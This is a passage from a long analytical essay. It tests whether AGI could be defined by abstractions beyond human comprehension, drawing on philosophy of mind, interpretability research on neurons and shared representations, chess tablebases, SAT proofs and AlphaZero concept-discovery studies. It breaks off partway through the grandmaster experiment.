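Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of a book of McGinn's essays, accepts that humans may never understand some things. But he objects that McGinn underestimates what people can do with tools. Without pencil and paper, our brains probably could not grasp long division, let alone calculus, and language has extended our thinking even further. Dennett is also unimpressed by the example of the monkey that can't understand the answers to questions about electrons, because it doesn't understand the questions either and so isn't even puzzled. He asks for a real creature that definitely understands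 a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

Dennett's request for an example is a serious problem for McGinn's view of consciousness, since people understand the question of what consciousness is. It is less of a problem for the comprehension criterion, because people might be as unaware of an AI's abstractions as monkeys are of electrons. Or researchers might find a pattern inside a network, ask what it stands for, and never be able to understand the answer. That would be the example Dennett wants, if anyone could show that the failure was permanent.

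Cognitive closure would still not show that AI will have such concepts, because some truths might be beyond both people and every machine they build.

### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can explain. His argument starts from the fact that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. According to Deutsch, this includes whatever happens in the mind of an alien or a machine. A person can follow the steps of any program, so although another mind could be faster than ours or hold more information, technology can make up the difference. Deutsch thinks that anyone who believes in a gap that no extra speed or memory could close is claiming that part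 of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch therefore rejects the idea that minds form a series from rats to monkeys to humans and on to minds we cannot understand. In his view, people, unlike monkeys, are universal explainers, and there is no higher kind of explainer.

Ruthenis's version of the argument relies on Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given unlimited memory. He says that human thought has this property, so people can model any mathematical object, at least with pen and paper. Some systems may be too large for a person to hold in mind, but he considers this a quantitative limit. He adds that people can reason about a group of parts, such as a market, without modeling every part.

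If Deutsch and Ruthenis are right, humans can in principle comprehend any abstraction. A criterion for AGI that required an incomprehensible one would then rule out AGI, however capable machines became. Ruthenis would have to reject that criterion, since he believes AGI is possible.

### Simulating a process and understanding it

The weak point of the universality argument is the step from being able to carry out a computation to being able to understand it. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly two operations per weight, or 200 billion in all, to produce one word or part of a word. At one operation per second, a person who never slept would need about 6,300 years to do this by hand. After finishing, the person might still have no idea why the model produced that word.

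Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same problem. Weinberg wrote that if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would recognize the water's turbulence or temperature in it. A reader would need to already have those concepts, or invent them, to find either one.

Searle's man in the Chinese room is an even clearer case, since he carries out every step of the program but understands no Chinese. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. This reply may be a good defense of the idea that machines can think, but it doesn't help the universality argument, which is supposed to show that the man could understand.

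Deutsch could answer that explaining is more than simulating, and that people can create new explanations without limit. But the universality of computation does not prove that they can. An ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, and most laptops understand nothing. Deutsch would say that they lack the right program. The question is then whether the human mind runs a program that can understand every concept, or only a very large range of them. Ruthenis's point about grouping leaves a similar question open. People have found useful ways to group atoms and traders, but this does not show that they could find or learn every useful grouping.

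The history of science gives Deutsch some support. People have learned to reason about electrons, curved spacetime and spaces with infinitely many dimensions, none of which their ancestors needed to understand to survive. But this record is biased, since it contains only the concepts that people managed to grasp. Both sides agree that human speed and memory are limited, but they still dispute whether there are limits in principle to what humans can understand.

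### Concepts that people do not have

The most direct recent discussion of incomprehensible concepts in AI is *Xeno-Interpretability*, from September 2026. It separates them from ideas that people merely haven't thought of. Other researchers have looked for scientific hypotheses that make sense but that no existing research community is likely to propose. Once an AI states such a hypothesis, scientists can understand it and test it. A "xeno-representation", by contrast, is a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. If M is the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the set of those that people can relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are the rest:

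X = M \ H

Researchers could study a member of X without knowing what it means. They could locate a pattern in the network, measure when it is active, alter it, and predict how the model's behavior will change. For example, a pattern might be active for a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might describe all four as involving a "broken expectation," but that could be only a rough translation of something more specific that the pattern represents.

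*Xeno-Interpretability* argues mathematically that such distinctions could exist. If each unit in a network could take any value on a continuous scale, the network would have infinitely many possible states. Every set of states is a possible property, and a theorem by Georg Cantor implies that there are more such sets than finite descriptions. Some properties would then have no finite description in any language.

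Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible properties. A long enough list could describe any of these properties, as the paper acknowledges, but the list might be too long to store. A network with only 100 units, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ states, and almost every property needs a description of about 10³⁰ bits, which is more than all the computers on Earth together could store.

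But a network could not use a property beyond all description either, because its weights and wiring, together with a rule for reading off the property, completely describe any property it computes. For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, this description comes to about 200 gigabytes. The counting argument therefore supports at most the possibility that a model's distinctions have no description short enough for a person to understand.

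A better argument is that many methods for finding concepts in networks start from a concept that people already have. To train a small model to detect sarcasm in a network's internal values, for instance, someone first has to label examples as sarcastic. Even when a method finds patterns without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can name the results. That they have mostly found familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that networks contain no others. But this argument gives no evidence that unfamiliar concepts exist, and *Xeno-Interpretability* reports no experiments that found any. Its sample representations are hypothetical, and one of them, the "echoid", is strange but easy to describe. It makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a spelling feature.

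The strength of the claim is also unclear. The paper presents xeno-representations as beyond what people can understand, but defines them by the concepts people have now. It also expresses the hope that research will lead to partial translation and, where possible, full understanding. Some xeno-representations might therefore be like electronics in AD 500, which people had no concepts for but were capable of understanding.

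### One rule under each reading

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of reading. Suppose a hospital uses a network to choose between two drugs, A and B. The network takes in 5,000 yes-or-no facts about a patient, x₁ to x₅₀₀₀, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has learned to combine them into a score:

q = Σ wᵢⱼₖ xᵢ xⱼ xₖ, summed over every group of three different facts

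If q is above a certain threshold, the network recommends drug B. The number of terms is

5,000 × 4,999 × 4,998 / 6 ≈ 20.8 billion.

Someone who spent five seconds on each weight would need about 3,300 years to read them all. If the facts interacted only in pairs, there would be about 12.5 million weights, which would take six years of eight-hour days to read. So a fairly small change to the rule can determine whether a person could read it in a lifetime.

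The score is an abstraction despite its size. The network uses 20.8 billion numbers to sort all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁵, possible combinations of facts. It drops an enormous amount of detail relative to the number of combinations, though not by human standards.

Doctors can easily understand the output, "give drug B", but they can't read the whole mechanism. Whether they can understand the concept depends on what the patients with high scores have in common. Researchers might find that nearly all the weights reflect how quickly a patient's liver breaks down drug A. A doctor could then learn the concept in an afternoon, even though there were too many weights to read. But the weights might not reflect any such simple idea, and every summary short enough to learn might put many patients in the wrong group. The concept would then be too complex for anyone to master, though not mysterious.

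The table shows whether the rule is incomprehensible under each reading:

| What people try to understand | Not yet understood | Too long or complex for a lifetime | Impossible in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output: "give drug B" | No | No | No |
| The mechanism: a sum of 20.8 billion terms | Yes | Yes | No, since each step is simple arithmetic |
| The concept: what high-scoring patients share | Yes, until someone finds out | Only if no short description is accurate | Disputed: McGinn's view allows it, Deutsch's does not |

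### The most plausible reading

The criterion is most plausible if it concerns concepts rather than outputs or mechanisms. A simple search can produce an incomprehensible output, as it did with the 200-terabyte proof, and almost every large network has a mechanism that nobody can follow in full.

Defining "beyond human comprehension" as "not yet understood" makes the test too weak because, as with the AI effect, an explanation alone could turn AGI back into narrow AI. Requiring that understanding be impossible in principle is too strong. No system could meet that condition if Deutsch is right, and if McGinn is right, people would find it very hard to confirm that a system had met it.

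The remaining reading is that a concept is beyond human comprehension if nobody could learn it in a lifetime, even with computers and good teaching. This assumes only that human speed and memory are limited, which both sides of the dispute accept. It also gives some reason to connect incomprehensible concepts with advanced AI, since a machine with far more memory than a person could use concepts that a person could not hold in mind. But the connection is loose, because the drug network might have such a concept and still only be able to choose between two drugs.

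To show that a system had a concept beyond human comprehension, researchers would have to locate the concept and check that the system uses it. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features found inside a network matched understandable patterns in the input but had little effect on what the network did. Researchers would also have to show that the system uses the concept in many different situations. Otherwise it might be a long list of memorized cases, which would be hard to learn only because of its length.

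They would then have to show that people cannot learn the concept well enough to predict when it applies in new cases, even after studying examples and explanations. A single failed course would prove little, because the teaching may have been at fault, as it may have been in Ai and colleagues' study.

The hardest part would be to rule out a short explanation that nobody has found yet. No general procedure can find the shortest description, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. But researchers could measure how accuracy improves as explanations get longer. If the best one-page explanation of the drug score predicted the network's choice for 95% of patients, the concept would be largely learnable. If one page gave 60%, a hundred pages 63% and ten thousand pages 70%, the concept would probably be beyond human comprehension, though someone might still find a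 better short explanation.

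## Whether more capable systems form concepts that people cannot follow

Even a network that only chooses between two drugs might use a concept that nobody could learn, so anyone who wants incomprehensible concepts to mark the boundary of AGI needs a reason to expect them in general systems in particular. The best argument for this runs as follows:

1. A system needs better abstractions to perform better.
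2. Up to the human level, better abstractions are more like human ones.
3. Above the human level, better abstractions depart from human ones.
4. So when people can no longer follow a system's abstractions, it has passed the human level.

### Olah's curve

The argument comes mainly from a graph by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research who later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described the graph after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's views. The graph shows how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger, and it has four stages:

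- Simple models are clear. A linear regression that predicts house prices might add $20,000 for each bedroom, and anyone can read that number.
- Intermediate models use confused concepts. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on mixtures that don't quite match anything real.
- Models near the human level use crisp concepts that people recognize.
- Stronger models use concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

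Olah's evidence came from image models. He had found InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014, easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. In a comment on a later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he added that a network that recognizes handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no middle layer and very hard if it has one. Larger networks of this kind are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah stressed that these impressions were not systematic and that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition". The impressions also cover only the graph's dip and recovery, while its turn to alien concepts was a guess about models that did not exist yet.

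Olah also suggested that the dip may occur because the harder-to-interpret models memorized quirks of their training data or packed several unrelated concepts into the same units, which researchers call superposition. The pattern could also be specific to vision models.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that language models go through the confused stage. The smallest transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) are easier to interpret than large ones, which he called "completely unlike images". The post's author replied that tiny transformers might belong with the clear, simple models, while the large ones had not yet come out of the dip. This would make the curve fit Nanda's observation, but without an independent way to tell where the dip is, the curve is very hard to test, because anyone can place the easy models before the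 dip and the hard ones in it. The recovery is in dispute even for images, since one commenter linked to the paper *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

Another commenter pointed out that "interpretable" can refer to an amount or a share. If people understand 9 of a tiny model's 10 abilities and 1,000 of a large model's 10,000, they understand far more abilities in the large model but a much smaller share of them. The comprehension criterion depends on neither figure. It requires only one abstraction that people can't understand, so a model could meet it even if people understood 99.9% of what the model does.

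### Whether models come to share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a general reason to expect different minds to share concepts. To predict how a tank of gas will affect things outside it, one needs to know its temperature and pressure but almost nothing about individual molecules. Wentworth thinks that in much of the world, a few summary facts likewise contain nearly all the information needed to predict effects elsewhere. He expects many kinds of mind to settle on the same summaries because these depend on the world rather than on the mind.

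*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes, and tests, the idea that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this comparison, the shadows are the pictures and texts that a network receives.

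To compare two models, X and Y, they checked which items each model represents as similar. For every item i, they listed the k items nearest to it in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists:

score = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If each list has 10 items and 3 of them match, item i contributes 0.3. Two models with identical lists score 1.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training goal. The models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared each model's lists of the most similar items. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched more closely also did better on tests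 of common sense and mathematics. But the highest score was only about 0.16, and they leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. Two unrelated models would score about 10/999, or 0.01, with lists of 10 drawn from 1,000 items, so 0.16 is probably well above chance but far below the score of 1 that identical lists would get.

A smaller study of color bears more directly on human concepts. Language models trained only on text represent colors in roughly the arrangement that people perceive, and Huh and colleagues got a similar arrangement from the colors in photographs. They explain this by how often things occur together. Some training methods make the similarity of two items, a and b, approach

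log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4. In an idealized world where each event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions would occur together at the same rates, and a model trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and texts leave things out. No photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse.

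Huh and colleagues also argue that general systems should converge on similar representations, because fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for one. They limit this claim to systems that do many things. A program that predicts protein structures and a car that follows lanes may have little in common, and a specialized system may do best with shortcuts that are "detached from reality". If Huh and colleagues are right, this is awkward for the comprehension criterion, because strange concepts are more likely in narrow systems, while general systems should have concepts that other minds share.

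Neither hypothesis predicts that AI systems' concepts will suddenly diverge from people's once the systems surpass human ability. If the world determines which abstractions are useful, a superhuman system should find the ones that people use and then add more. Concluding that people could not follow the additional abstractions requires a further assumption, for instance that they are too large for human memory.

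### Objections to the evidence for convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two faults in the usual measurements of similarity between models (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Many similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

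To correct for both faults, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, and calculated the best match again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold c that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the observed score is below c. With an observed score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.04, it would be 0.125. After this correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items. Agreement about which items are neighbors survived, though the models did not agree on how far apart the neighbors were.

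*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbor lists are local and ignore exact distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network for each model, then counted how many links two models shared. Agreement on these links survived the correction too, and generally grew as the models became more capable.

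They then gave each shared link or neighbor less credit if the two models disagreed about its length:

credit = exp(−|ln d_X − ln d_Y| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other gets half credit. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 1% reduces the credit to 0.37. As You and colleagues made the test stricter, agreement fell and the advantage of the more capable models shrank. This is weak evidence that the models have different concepts, since two people who agree that a fox is more like a dog than like a car are unlikely to agree to within 1% on how much more.

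Some philosophical critics accept that representations align but reject the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are supposed to converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that Huh and colleagues may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation. The argument for alien concepts requires only that models' concepts become more like ours as the models improve, not that Plato's ideal reality exists.

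But the experiments don't show even that. Two models can have the same reason for judging pictures to be similar without anybody being able to state it. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may agree because they learned from the same human material. Developers also often try to make AI resemble human thinking, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Systems that learn mostly from something other than people might not converge in this way.

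### The neurons of current models

Interpretability researchers have tested more directly whether people can follow a model's concepts, and the results in 2023 were discouraging. Anthropic's researchers concluded on their Transformer Circuits Thread that a network's individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

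Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he did a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He stressed that these figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

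Researchers had long cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata noticed that both contain a V shape, and the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table. He later clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the shape, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. He also found that other neurons developed in stages. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

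Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, one of the models that inspired Olah's curve, also undermines the curve's confused stage. Hardly any neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones were also clear, but their concepts were coarser. Where a large version had neurons for many specific kinds of car, a small one had a neuron for cars in general. A lack of capacity apparently makes concepts broader, not more confused, and the dip Olah saw had more to do with poor design and weak tools.

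The figures of 1.7% understandable neurons in 2023 and 90% in 2026 are not directly comparable because, as Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, they measure different things. The 2023 project tested whether a short explanation could predict a neuron's activity, while the 2026 audit tested whether the neuron had one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model had not changed since 2023, so the higher figure came entirely from better tools and a different standard.

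Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published more detailed tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so people can ignore most weak activity without missing much.
- AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
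- They switched off neurons and replaced their strong activity with values that a model guessed from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in this way.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text makes the test easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any random passage will obviously be about something else. The 73% figure is better evidence, since vague descriptions would not have produced the right values. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

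Anthropic published similar results two weeks later, using a different method. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. In one Llama model, a neuron was active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. In both cases, it contributed the name "John". In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Single facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

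The descriptions also have some practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what they seemed to mean and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than programs trained on labeled examples.

### What remains unexplained

Some of the people closest to this research have been much less optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that researchers had found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, they had found at most about 3%. Amodei also expected there to be millions of circuits, the chains of steps that connect these concepts, but researchers had traced only a few.

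Researchers had found the 30 million concepts by training a second model to pick out meaningful combinations of neurons. This method later lost much of its appeal. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different concepts from the same model, and that concepts that had seemed exact turned out to be vague. One that apparently meant "God" could activate on any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no clear connection to religion. These failures show that a neat label is weak evidence of understanding, so the neuron descriptions of 2026 should also be treated with caution.

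Nanda told reporters that Cammarata's work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely. According to Hindustan Times, he also worried that individually harmless neurons might be dangerous in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world.

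The point of the socks joke matters for the comprehension criterion because a language model could have neurons that are each easy to understand but combine them in ways no one can follow. The drug network similarly combines facts any doctor could understand into a score that perhaps nobody could learn. Most of the 2026 results concern single neurons, so they are evidence against the idea that a model's basic vocabulary is alien, but they don't rule out alien combinations.

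Some of the unexplained neurons may also represent alien concepts. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% were unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. But failing to explain a neuron is weak evidence that nobody could. In one of the strongest current language models, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses written in a code called Base64, and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them.

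Nobody has yet properly tested the end of Olah's curve. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so models have become much larger with no visible shift toward alien concepts. But these models are weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and they learned largely from human writing. To find the predicted break, researchers would have to study a system in a field where it clearly surpasses every person and look for the concepts that explain its advantage.

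### Fewer concepts instead of stranger ones

Even in such a field, a machine might not need alien concepts. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) describes problem-solving as a mixture of prior knowledge and search, and defines a concept as anything that reshapes the search. In a well-known puzzle, for example, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes that each cover two squares. Someone could try a huge number of arrangements without learning whether any of them works. But each domino must cover one light and one dark square, and the missing corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color are left and only 30 of the other. With the concept of coloring, a short count replaces the search and shows that no arrangement works.

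People depend on such shortcuts because they calculate slowly and can hold only a few things in mind. "Human mathematics is concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak," Asvin G. writes. A faster mind could use fewer concepts and search more. The four color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to 1,482 cases, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because no person could survey the key step, though that step involved no strange concepts.

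If machines mostly take this route, the first premise of the argument for the comprehension criterion is false, because better performance would not require better abstractions. Their results would be hard for people to follow because they were long, not because they contained alien ideas.

But speed can replace concepts only up to a point. Asvin G. considers a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible paths. A machine trying a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. A machine a million times faster would finish in about a day, but three more steps would cancel that advantage, since 100³ is a million. A concept that cut the options at each step from a hundred to ten would let the slower machine finish the original search in ten seconds. Asvin G. agrees that hard problems in mathematics and physics regularly need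 new concepts. Extra speed should therefore make machines less dependent on concepts, but powerful machines will still form them, and some could be too large for people to learn.

Cammarata reports that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. This suggests that a superhuman system might have millions of exact concepts, each of which a person could learn in a minute, but too many for anyone to learn in a lifetime. People could not understand the system as a whole, but it would not meet the criterion, which requires a single abstraction that people cannot understand.

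### A break above the human level

Even if Olah's curve is right in every detail, its alien stage begins only above the human level. Hubinger concluded from the curve that interpretability should be useful "all the way up to and including AGI", though perhaps not very far past it. A machine that could do every job as well as a competent professional would be AGI by most definitions. On Olah's curve it would have crisp, human concepts, so the comprehension criterion would classify it as narrow.

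A stricter definition of AGI does little to tie it to concepts that people cannot follow, because "the human level" has to mean the level of the best people. A top surgeon outperforms most other surgeons with concepts that they can understand and often learn. Similarly, a machine could outperform 99% of skilled adults using only ideas that some people already have. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at roughly that level. A machine's concepts would move beyond human understanding only when it surpassed everyone, and a general system that did so would already be a superintelligence.

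The curve also measures a system's strength rather than its breadth. If systems form alien concepts because they surpass people, a system that surpasses people at only one thing can form them too. A defender of the criterion could follow Yampolskiy and use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, but a superhuman specialist could still meet the criterion.

Real systems are also better in some areas than in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could not have reached the human level in everything at once. If such a system continued to improve, people would presumably become unable to follow its concepts in one field at a time. Mathematicians might be unable to follow its ideas about prime numbers while it still couldn't remember what a user had told it the day before.

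## Opaque narrow systems and understandable general ones

Researchers can test both halves of the comprehension criterion against actual systems. Abstractions that nobody can understand are not sufficient for AGI if a narrow system has one, and they are not necessary if a general system has no such abstractions.

### Tablebases and the 200-terabyte proof

Chess players can look up perfect play for any position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, in databases called endgame tablebases. A computer builds a tablebase by working backward. To find White's wins, it lists every position in which Black is in checkmate, then every position from which White can reach one of these in a single move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to one of those, and so on. It does the same for Black's wins, and the positions left over are draws. A king and queen against a lone king can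 stand in at most 37,200 ways, counting mirror images once. With seven pieces there are about 424 trillion positions, and a person looking at one per second would need more than 13 million years to see them all.

Some of these positions have a forced win that takes more than 500 moves, which no person could plan and no chess program could find during a game. Each move is correct because it leads to a position one move closer to checkmate, and when checkmate is still 300 moves away, that may be the only reason anyone can give.

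A narrow program also produced the proof about coloring Pythagorean triples. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes the use of a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions. Here the conditions were that no triple may be all red or all blue. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, because 3² + 4² = 5². If 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When a chain like this forces some number to be both red and blue, the solver rules out that combination of starting colors.

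A valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes a second to check. But the numbers up to 7,825 have about 10²³⁵⁵ possible colorings, and the proof had to rule out every one. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, which 800 processor cores finished in about two days. They write that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information". *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check of the result, using a program that a computer had verified to be correct. The reconstructed proof took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 in another, so its size depends partly on notation, and a much shorter proof may exist.

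Neither case refutes the exact form of the criterion, because that form requires an abstraction and neither system involves one. A tablebase keeps every detail that matters to the game, and the SAT solver only applied simple rules billions of times. A defender can therefore dismiss both cases, but can then no longer support the criterion with the popular argument that a machine must be generally intelligent if it does things nobody can explain.

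### Patterns that people cannot see

A network that has learned its own patterns is a harder case for the defender. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied networks that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" and "cat". Researchers already knew that changing the pixels of a dog picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a network classify it as a cat. Many had assumed that these mistakes were malfunctions.

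Ilyas and colleagues altered many pictures in this way and labeled each one with the category that the network now gave it. To a person, the pictures looked mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats. They then trained a new network only on these pictures, and it recognized unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns must therefore occur in real pictures of cats and help networks identify them, even though people cannot see them.

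Such a network can only sort pictures, using patterns it formed itself. If nobody could understand those patterns, that would refute the claim of sufficiency. But people can understand things they cannot see, as they do ultraviolet light with the help of instruments. The experiment showed that the patterns are invisible to people and predictive, but it did not test whether someone could learn what the patterns have in common.

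In at least one case, researchers worked out an abstraction that had puzzled them. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Without being taught a method, the network turned addition into rotation around a circle. Park points out that researchers could decode it only because they already knew the mathematics of rotations and waves. Without that knowledge, the network would have looked just as mysterious as the picture classifier, even though it could only add.

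There is no undisputed real example of a narrow system with an abstraction that people could never learn. But a definition has to fit possible systems as well as existing ones, and nothing about narrowness seems to prevent such an abstraction. Suppose a general system had one that it used only to predict how proteins fold. If engineers copied the parts of the system that do this and deleted the rest, they would have a narrow system with the same abstraction. A defender of the definition would have to argue that this is always impossible because an incomprehensible abstraction depends on everything else the system has learned, and nobody has given a good reason to think that it does.

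### The chess concepts of AlphaZero

The most thorough attempt to find a machine's own concepts and teach them to people concerns AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network, although it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans don't have. They place these in M − H, the part of machine knowledge (M) that lies outside human knowledge (H).

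They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights for the units in one layer of the network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. For each step t, the researchers recorded the layer's values z⁺ₜ along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ along a worse one. They then searched for a vector with as little total weight as possible that satisfied

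v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. If the concept is consistently stronger in the line that AlphaZero prefers, it may be part of the reason AlphaZero chose that line. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

This gave them many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

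- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, and trained it on examples. They kept a concept if this student then did better on new examples, and better than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement that the student start out with less than 20% agreement removed 97.6% of the candidates.
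- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced patterns in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

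The novelty filter compares only games, so it could count as new an idea that players know but that seldom comes up in their games.

Four grandmasters then took part. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

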